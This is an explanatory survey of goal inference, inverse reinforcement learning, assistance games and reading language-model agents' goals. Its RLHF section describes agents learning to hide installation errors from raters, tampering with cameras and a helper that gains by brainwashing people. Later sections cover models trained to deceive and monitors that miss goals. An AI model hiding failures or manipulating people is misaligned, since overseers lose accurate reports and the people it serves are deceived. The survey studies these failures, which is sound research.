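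The number of turns the model spent watching had a correlation of 0.94 with the number people spent when there was one chest, and 0.91 when there were three. A version that weighed the costs but ignored the character's goals and beliefs had correlations of 0.66 and 0.67. One that inferred the goals and beliefs but ignored the costs had correlations of 0.06 and 0.41, mainly because it kept watching when the cost of exploring was low. The results cover when people choose to watch and don't measure how accurate their inferences about the character were.

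### When the agent saw something the record omits

So far the observer has usually known what the agent could see, but records of real decisions often leave out information that people acted on. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors choosing between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is better for the rest. Every doctor chooses correctly, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. A standard IRL method would infer that Treatment B is better and that a quarter of the doctors are making a mistake.

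The data fit both explanations equally well. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors, and ask how much hidden information there must be for the recorded actions to look near-optimal. Their method first runs ordinary IRL on the recorded variables. It then freezes the resulting reward function and gives each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital, its own adjustment:

adjusted reward(x, a) = shared reward(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₖ(a)

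Here x is what the dataset records at that moment and μₖ is one of a set of reference points. The function κ is 1 at the reference point and falls towards 0 with distance from it, so each adjustment zₖ(a) makes action a more or less attractive only in situations like μₖ. The algorithm searches for adjustments that explain the actions while keeping the sum of their absolute values small. Because an adjustment applies to the whole episode, it can represent a lasting fact about the patient, which the hidden rewards in Rust's model cannot.

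The size of an adjustment is measured in units of reward, so it depends on the temperature. Suppose each doctor makes one decision and λ is 0.3, the value Benac and colleagues use throughout. Ordinary IRL fits the three-to-one split by making Treatment B worth 0.3 × log 3 ≈ 0.33 more than Treatment A. To give every actual choice a probability of 0.95, the method must add 1.21 to Treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and 0.55 to Treatment B for the others, an average of 0.72 per decision. At λ = 0.6, all these figures would double, even though the same reading would be missing from the dataset. Sizes can therefore be compared only between analyses that use the same temperature and similar reference points.

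The researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and real intensive-care records. In the navigation tasks, an agent turns left or right at one or two places depending on something that only it can see. In the cancer simulator, an expert decides every month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The intensive-care records show how clinicians treated low blood pressure, with drugs, fluids, both or neither. In the cancer and intensive-care tests, the researchers removed some of the recorded variables to see whether the adjustments grew.

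| Data | What the observer could see | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns with one hidden cause | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns with separate causes | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
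| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and uninformative variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures count only the places where the agent has to choose a direction. Elsewhere, ordinary IRL was already almost perfect.

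The higher accuracy alone is not evidence that information is missing, because the algorithm fits each adjustment to the same actions that the adjustment then has to explain, and a large enough adjustment could encode the whole sequence of actions. The size of the adjustment is more informative. In the navigation tasks, the adjustment for one hidden cause was about the same size whether the cause affected one turn or two, while the adjustment for two separate causes was more than twice as large. In the intensive-care data, adding uninformative variables hardly changed the size, but adding all the recorded variables more than halved it.

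The method can also show where the record is inadequate. When the observer of the cancer simulator knew only the time, ordinary IRL did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments appeared near those months. A hospital could use a result like this to identify which decisions need better records.

The method can't distinguish missing information from bad decisions. With every recorded variable included, the intensive-care data still required an adjustment of 5.63. That might reflect what clinicians saw at the bedside, but it might also reflect errors, habits that vary between wards, or disagreement about what matters most for the patient. The method would represent any of these as hidden information because it assumes near-optimal decisions. It also doesn't recover the missing variable, though in the navigation tasks the adjustments did sort the episodes into the right groups.

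To find out whether the doctors in the example were using blood pressure or making mistakes, someone would have to change what the doctors can see. One way is to have them judge written cases that leave out the blood pressure reading. If they choose Treatment A because of the reading, the split in their choices should largely disappear. If a quarter of them are wrong about Treatment A, those doctors should still choose it.

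## What goal inference can give a system that must learn human values

Value learning means building a system that works out what people want and acts on it. Goal inference is an obvious way to try this, because records of human behaviour are plentiful and nobody has to write the values down. Paul Christiano's essay on the "easy goal inference problem" describes a system that observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions along the way.

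The system should infer what the human's reward function is and try to increase the human's reward, rather than adopt that function as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning. The robot should learn that they want coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

The case for learning human values through goal inference has three premises: that people roughly act on their values, that an observer can model the ways they fail to do so, and that a reward function inferred from familiar situations remains correct in new ones.

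### Whether people act for their values

In a narrow task such as driving across town, the driver clearly wants to arrive, and a simple model of the driver's errors is close enough. Christiano thinks goal inference can work in such tasks but probably not for designing a city or running a company, where people's choices have consequences far outside any simple domain.

Some behaviour may not express values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions in the video must classify the blow as a choice or not, and the later inference can't check that label because the data don't include the pilot's mental state. In other cases it is unclear which value the behaviour expresses. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, so it is hard to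 say which price reflected what the goods were worth to them.

These cases don't refute a premise that only says "roughly". They do mean that much depends on the observer's model of mistakes.

### Splitting behaviour into values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour alone can supply that model. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill and biases. They assume the observer knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

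Suppose a man always eats salad at lunch and crisps late at night, although both are available each time. All these explanations fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Salad at any hour | Well at lunch, badly at night | Hide the crisps at night |
| Crisps at any hour | Badly at lunch, well at night | Hide the salad at lunch |
| Salad at lunch, crisps at night | Always well | Leave him alone |
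| Crisps at lunch, salad at night | Always badly | Swap his meals |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Anything at all |

The crisp-lover who chooses badly at lunch is the salad-lover with two signs reversed. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

and the reversed pair fits the behaviour exactly. The softmax rule has the same symmetry. Reversing the sign of every action value and of the temperature leaves exp(Q/λ) unchanged, so an observer who takes λ to be positive has already assumed that people favour their better options.

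Unlike with the cat and the jammed flap, watching the man in a second environment wouldn't help, because the observer already knows what he would do in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a helper does in this position, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

A preference for simple explanations does little to rule out silly pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. But some silly pairs are hardly any longer. Given the policy, it takes only a few lines to define a reward of 1 for whatever the man does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that picks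 the highest reward. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds almost nothing to its length.

They also argue that the sensible pair is longer than the silly ones, since it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part is a conjecture, and a reasonable objection is that if the brain does combine values with a planning process, the shortest program for the man's behaviour may contain both, which would make the sensible pair about as short as any other. Even then, the sensible pair would only tie with the others, including the reversed pair. A prior that favours shorter programs might prefer either the sensible or the reversed pair by some fixed factor, but which one could depend on the programming language, and no observation of the man would change the odds between them.

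Christiano made a similar point without the theorem when he described the "easy goal inference problem". Suppose we had unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered it wide open. Better prediction doesn't solve it, because a perfect model of the person also reproduces their mistakes. A system meant to do better than the person must know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and ordinary training data doesn't label those parts.

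An observer who thinks of a particular bias can model it. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. An observer who allows only for random slips is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, this observer attributes the whole sequence to random slips and returns roughly to its original estimate. An observer who also considers that Alice might give too much weight to immediate costs never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

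An observer can correct only for biases that its model includes. If the model leaves out forgetting, someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* raises the same concern about the usual models, in which people act optimally, follow a softmax rule or maximise causal entropy. Human behaviour is more complicated than any of these, so the resulting errors may be systematic and may not average out.

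### Whether the inferred reward stays right

A wrong reward function can predict familiar behaviour very well. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the real goal could be right every time, but small errors in other parts of the model could easily push its accuracy below 99 per cent. If the person were studying for an exam, a helper that relied on the first model might cancel the exam and supply more revision, because the model treats revision as the thing the person enjoys.

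The available data make this mistake more likely. Online services mostly hold short records of many people, and even their long records leave out what happens offline. A long record may show a student reading course notes for months but omit the exam and the job it led to.

A powerful system can also create new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from the sales that they like the products. Uncertainty about values doesn't necessarily prevent such manipulation. Suppose a helper is 99 per cent sure that a person's present values are the right ones, and gives a 1 per cent chance that whatever they pursued after brainwashing would be what they truly valued. If the helper leaves the person alone, they get 10 on either view. If it brainwashes them into loving something easy to supply, they get 9.5 by their present values and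 100 on the other view. The expected score from brainwashing is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4, so the helper does better by brainwashing them.

### Shared assumptions and other evidence

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, will settle the rest. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, an essay on the same problem, says we may attribute preferences to people either to predict them or to find out what would satisfy them. A system trained only to predict does not need the assumptions that serve the second purpose.

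The assumptions people share about each other easily rule out the explanation that a man always chooses the meal he likes least. They help less in deciding whether a man who eats crisps in the evening prefers salad but gives in to temptation, or just likes crisps at that time of day. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in different ways, that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument. A designer who uses human assumptions therefore still has to decide whose to use.

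Evidence about how an agent makes decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob is betting as though he has it. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The call fits both goals, though they are opposites. An observer could distinguish them by examining her decision procedure. If she wants to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. But the observer has to know what the quantities in her head represent, which is much harder with a brain than with a program whose variables have helpful names.

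The simplest way to get other evidence is to ask people what they value. Their answers are behaviour too, and Christiano's table would already include them, so asking doesn't get around the theorem by itself. It works if we assume that the answers are mostly sincere and informed, which is a much weaker assumption than a full theory of human bias but is enough to exclude the reversed planner.

### The assistance game

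In the assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The human knows θ, which represents what the human wants, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ. Each player sees what the other does. Both receive more reward when the robot knows θ, so the human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to ask and learn, though no rule requires them to.

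Finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP whose hidden state includes θ, so the robot needs only the current state of the world and its belief about θ to choose its best action.

In their example, the human makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and it assumes that the human chooses as if the robot were not there. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

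| Human makes | Worth | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. For any θ, making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two of a kind leads to 92θ or 92(1 − θ), depending on the kind. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that expects this still responds to one of each by making 50 of each, so neither player has a reason to change.

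People also made an extra effort to teach in the experiments on showing versus doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human steering a robot around a grid, with 500 random reward functions per condition. Demonstrations planned to be informative gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations that went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The robot also did best when it modelled the human as only moderately reliable, which is consistent with the argument for less committed models.

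The game still needs a model of human error. The robot has to assume how θ leads to action, and if it assumed the reversed planner, it would draw the opposite conclusion from every demonstration. Its questions also depend on its prior. If the prior excludes the true θ, the robot can become confident of a wrong one and stop asking.

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which scales the approach to a game like Minecraft, notes that earlier work had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Planning over beliefs in general is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone, so *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for problems in which one step can resolve all the robot's uncertainty.

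*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and each learn their own policy. It measures how far they fall short of a benchmark set at 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best achievable value. Over T rounds, their total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two first agree on what sequences of human actions will mean, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

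All this assumes that the human and the robot want the same thing. When a robot serves several people, one of them may gain by exaggerating their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of this problem in which people first demonstrate their preferences and the robot then maximises the sum of their rewards. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose an option that is worse for them during the demonstration, and the paper explores how far this discourages people from misleading it.

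### When the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's runs. Developers fit a reward function to these comparisons and train the system to score well on it. The usual analysis assumes that the people saw everything that happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, warn of plans that look excellent on camera because the system has tampered with the cameras. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training does when people see only part of what happened.

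In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package, CUDA. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The rater sees only the log, so the agent can hide a failure by running the installation with its error messages switched off, but a hidden failure subtracts another 1.

If the log mentions the driver and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who gives the hidden failure a probability q values this log at

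(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5) = 1 − 6q.

A failure that appears in the log has a total of −4. A hidden failure has a total of 1 − 6q, so it gets a better rating whenever q is below 5/6. Even a rater who is 80 per cent sure that a failure was hidden prefers a log without an error message to one that reports the failure.

The next table compares each course of action's actual average value with its apparent value. In the first case, CUDA installs successfully half the time and q is 0.5. In the second, it succeeds one time in ten and q is 0.9.

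| After the driver, the agent | First case: real | First case: apparent | Second case: real | Second case: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Standard RLHF selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater. In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In the second case, the agent should stop, but a suspicious rater would take that as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to leave a visible record. They call this overjustification.

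They prove that when the state fully determines what the rater sees, these are the only ways such training can go wrong. A policy's apparent value minus its real value equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, this difference must be larger for the trained policy, so it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. The argument doesn't depend on the agent intending to mislead anyone.

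Developers could instead fit the reward function with a model of what the rater believes on reading each log. This correction produced the best policy in three of four simulated tests where standard RLHF chose a suboptimal one. It failed in the first case above, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Developers can therefore learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the comparisons. If the rater considers them equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits as well as −10 for a success with error messages on and 30 for one with them off. The second pair would train the agent to hide errors, so this ambiguity, unlike reward shaping, can change which policy is best. The second case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed the correct result there to luck.

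The correction also requires the developers to know the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if no ambiguity of this kind remains. Letting the rater question the system about what it did would also help, but that requires a reliable way to find out what the system knows, which is the open problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe.

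### When the learner's own beliefs are inexact

The learner may also have to guess what happened using an estimated world model, as in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. The paper's bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first is sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The other two come from inexact beliefs and from a term that keeps the estimate stable, and more comparisons do not reduce them. At the paper's recommended setting, these two parts together grow with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires beliefs that are four times as accurate.

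How quickly belief errors build up depends on the world. The proof requires

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O) < 1,

where κ_P is the smallest overlap between where two different states can lead under the same action, and κ_O is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. When these overlaps are large, the past matters less and old errors fade. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_O = 0.3, α is 0.62, and the accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − 0.62) ≈ 2.6 times the error added at each step. In the Tiger problem, listening never moves the tiger, so κ_P is 0 and α can't fall below 1 however the growls behave. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the Tiger problem, although a learner might still do well there. The paper acknowledges that its condition can be too strict for worlds that change little or predictably.

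The bound also weakens quickly as the largest possible gap in total reward between two runs grows. It divides the sampling and belief errors by a number that is about 0.1 when the gap is 2 and about 0.00005 when the gap is 10. If raters almost always prefer the better run, we can infer little from their choices about how much better it is, just as we can infer little from a hard agent's choices about the strength of its preferences.

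In this analysis, only the learner's beliefs are inexact. The raters choose according to the rewards expected under correct beliefs about each run. If information missing from a log misled the raters, their comparisons would contain errors that the bound does not account for.

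## Inferring the goals of language-model agents

People now need to work out what goals machines are pursuing, which is the reverse of value learning. Many of these machines are language-model agents, which take actions such as running code or moving through a simulated maze.

### Why animals are easier to read

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, start from the idea that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets us work out the third. We can usually guess an animal's desires, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. Its actions are then evidence of what it believes. We have no comparable list of desires for language models. Their beliefs are also less stable than an animal's, because a sentence in the prompt can change them. A model's goals and beliefs are therefore both uncertain,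 as with the confident and keen agents who open the same boxes.

People sometimes reveal what they really believe by acting in a way that contradicts what they say. A chatbot that only produces text takes no other actions to compare with its statements, so if it makes a claim in one conversation and denies it in another, it is unclear which statement should count as its belief.

Smith and colleagues give an example from a test designed to make models lie. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B gives a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to deceive a dangerous user. But it often adds that it answered this way to disrupt the user's plan, which defeats the purpose of deceiving them. The researchers suggest that Gemma was inclined both to refuse and to follow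 the instruction to give one letter, and that a wrong letter was a compromise. They also say Gemma may have meant to deceive the user but been unable to suppress its habit of adding a disclaimer.

Changing the situation can help, as it did with the cat and the jammed flap. When Google's Gemini was playing characters such as a secret agent who lies to the President, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify as Gemini again. This was much less effective after a prompt had told it that it was Qwen, a rival model. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not create the same resistance. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

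### Whether an agent's errors make sense to the agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the internal states as well as the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent could see the whole of a maze drawn in text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 mazes and counted how many of its moves were on a shortest path.

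The figure was 97 per cent in the smallest mazes, which were 7 squares wide, and 79 per cent in the largest, which were 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, but adding a key that opened nothing affected the agent. It picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the agent collected it 67 per cent of the time. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that the agent slightly valued keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association interfered with the task.

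A wrong move can also come from a wrong picture of the maze. To recover that picture, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts what each square contains from the model's activations (the numbers its network computes). Using activations from just before the model began to reason, the probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, but it was poor at finding walls.

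The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the agent's mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That conclusion is plausible, but 58 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparison with random moves. In an open maze, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so even a random wrong move will often look right on an inaccurate map. The real maze also accounted for the agent's behaviour slightly better, with 87 per cent of moves optimal there and 83 per cent optimal on the decoded map. Because the researchers trained the probe to reproduce the real maze, a mistake on the decoded map may come from the probe rather than the agent.

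A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the agent moves differently. Arghal and colleagues replaced the agent's activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activations never changed the move in 456 attempts, whereas replacing those of all the layers always did. So a layer doesn't necessarily control the move by itself just because the probe can decode a map from it.

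They had also planned to hide parts of the maze, which would have shown how the agent acts on uncertain beliefs. They dropped the plan because GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps, walking into walls and heading for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more powerful model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. An observer who assumed the agent explored sensibly would misread these mistakes as evidence about its goal.

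### When actions don't follow from beliefs

Most methods of goal inference assume that an agent does what it believes will best achieve its goal, apart from some noise. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) tested this assumption in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using the same model in a maze with a key and a locked door. For each of 3,194 decisions, they used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state, assuming a softmax choice based on where each move would lead.

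The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief minus the expected value of the move the agent made. Suppose the decoded belief gives a probability of 0.7 that the key is to the right and 0.3 that it is to the left. If a step towards the key is worth 1 and a step away is worth 0, going right has an expected value of 0.7 and going left 0.3, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.4.

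The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs, however, became less precise after reasoning. In states outside its training data, the probe identified the agent's exact square 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

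However, a blurred belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the probabilities in the example were 0.5 and 0.5, the gap would be zero whichever way the agent went. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

The estimated values also predicted the agent's moves poorly, getting 29 per cent right before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The activations seem to contain enough information for a better prediction. In a separate maze with four rooms, the same method predicted 96 per cent of the moves when the researchers fitted it to an optimal planner's choices, but only 45 per cent when they fitted it to the agent's.

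More direct evidence comes from three moves in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model about the same position, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases can't show how common this is, and the separate question may have brought out information that the model didn't use when it moved.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. In the decisions where they had also asked about its beliefs, its preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of its six answers about the maze switched between right and wrong at the same time in only 14 of those cases. The text of its reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced that text with part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its own original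 move only 0.13 to 0.17.

Suppose a language-model agent correctly answers that a wall blocks its way, then walks into the wall. An observer who assumes that the agent acts on its beliefs has to conclude that it thought the way was clear or wanted to hit the wall. The agent's answer counts against the first explanation, and the second is absurd. The observer therefore also needs a model of how the agent gets from its beliefs to an action. A soft policy, which makes better actions more likely but allows for mistakes, is a reasonable substitute if the errors are independent. It could fail badly for an agent that keeps its earlier reasoning in its context, because one bad idea could then push many actions the same way. A growl that the agent heard and the observer missed can have the same effect.

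### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Even if an agent reasons perfectly and the observer knows its goal, its past behaviour may not determine what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* calculates how much uncertainty remains. It assumes that the agent maximises expected reward under its own world model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each action in the environment where the observer has watched the agent.

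The main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. Treatment B cures all of them, and A cures half. Each treatment cures a third of the other patients. Suppose everyone starts taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The system's choice depends on how well it expects each treatment to work for the three in five whose blood pressure the drug has changed, because they may not respond like people whose blood pressure was already good. Both of the following world models fit everything the observer has seen.

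| World model | Expected cures with A | Expected cures with B | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

The drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients who already had good blood pressure, so B still cures all of them and A still cures half, or 20 per cent of all patients. The other 60 per cent might all recover or all fail to recover under either treatment. The system could therefore believe that the advantage of B over A is as low as 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 or as high as (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out the system choosing either treatment. If more than two-thirds of patients had started with good blood pressure, with the same cure rates, the whole range would be above zero and the observer could be sure that the system would choose B.

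The range gets wider if the system has a goal of its own that only resembles the intended one. If the observer knows only that the system counts at least 90 per cent of cured patients as healthy by its own standard, the bounds are −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two standards are related, the bounds are −1 and 1, so the observer has learned nothing about the choice. The same happens if the observer knows the goal and the system learns that blood pressure will behave differently, but not how. Watching the system in other environments can narrow the range, because its behaviour in each one rules out some of the world models it might have.

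### Recovering an agent's world model

An observer who can give the agent goals may be able to learn its world model. *General agents contain world models* proved this for agents that can pursue a wide range of goals on request, provided they see the true state and don't act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions.

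The method makes the agent bet on how the world works. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the agent thinks a sticky door opens when pushed. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways: at most k of the next 20 pushes open the door, or more than k do. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. A perfect agent that knows the door opens 35 per cent of the time will bet on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7 onward. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is around a third.

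The agent can be imperfect, but it must succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would always reach at least half and reveal nothing. For an agent that reaches 80 per cent of the best possible success rate, Cifuentes's bound allows an error of up to 0.23 in the door example with 20 pushes and 0.016 with 2,000, so high accuracy requires competence at very long tasks.

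This works even if the agent can't see where it is, because after the first move, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. The agent will eventually push the door often enough, and no skill can change how often the door opens. The agent needs knowledge of the world only to choose the better bet.

This argument assumes that the world is finite, that every state can be reached from every other, and that there is no penalty for taking a long time. The goals must also refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the door. The proof recovers only the effects of actions, not the reliability of observations. In the Tiger problem, it would show where the agent expects the tiger to be after a door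 opens, but not how much the agent trusts its hearing.

A world model also doesn't show what the agent wants, because the observer chose the goals in this procedure. *General agents contain world models* points out that this method uses a known goal to recover the world model, and that IRL does the reverse. An agent that does whatever it is asked could have the same world model whether it would help people or steal from them when left alone. A recovered model would still be useful as an input to IRL, though the ambiguity from reward shaping would remain. The observer would also have to assume that the agent had honestly pursued the goals it was given.

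### How far internal evidence can break the ties

The best evidence so far that observers can read goals inside a language model comes from an experiment with programming tasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads (components that bring information forward from earlier text) whose outputs represented the next task. They copied these outputs into a separate run of the model and asked it what operation was taking place. When they took the outputs three tokens before the code for the task began, more than 90 per cent of the answers matched what the model went on to write.

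They also copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program. The model then carried out the same operation in C++ 96 per cent of the time, although this required different code. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the outputs changed what the model did.

However, the prompt had spelled out all the tasks, so the heads may just have carried the next item on a list. Reading them is useful for finding out which instruction a model is following, but it doesn't show what the model would pursue without instructions. The model could also still mostly do the next task when these 122 heads were cut off from the text, so the information can take other routes, and someone who monitored only these heads might miss a goal.

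In principle, internal evidence can separate explanations that fit the same behaviour. An observer who could read the probability each agent gives to the prize could tell the confident agent from the keen one. But the reading would have to track the agent's belief even when that belief was false, so researchers would need to test it on agents known to be mistaken. They would also need to show that changing the internal state being read changes what the agent does.

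Some ties between candidate goals may remain even with complete access to the network. For example, the network may contain neither of two reward functions that differ only by shaping. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece clears the way for another to attack. The program need not represent the idea of a discovered attack anywhere, because its search can find each such move separately. An agent's goal could likewise be a pattern in its behaviour with no single internal cause.

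A method for identifying goals is also difficult to check, because doing so requires agents whose goals are already known. Researchers can train a model to deceive people in certain situations, but Smith and colleagues point out that it may learn only a reflex, without any intention to deceive. To find out whether it has that intention, researchers have to see how its behaviour changes with the situation, which is again inference from behaviour. A model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal an intention to deceive, but a method tested only on such cases might miss intentions that the model never writes down.
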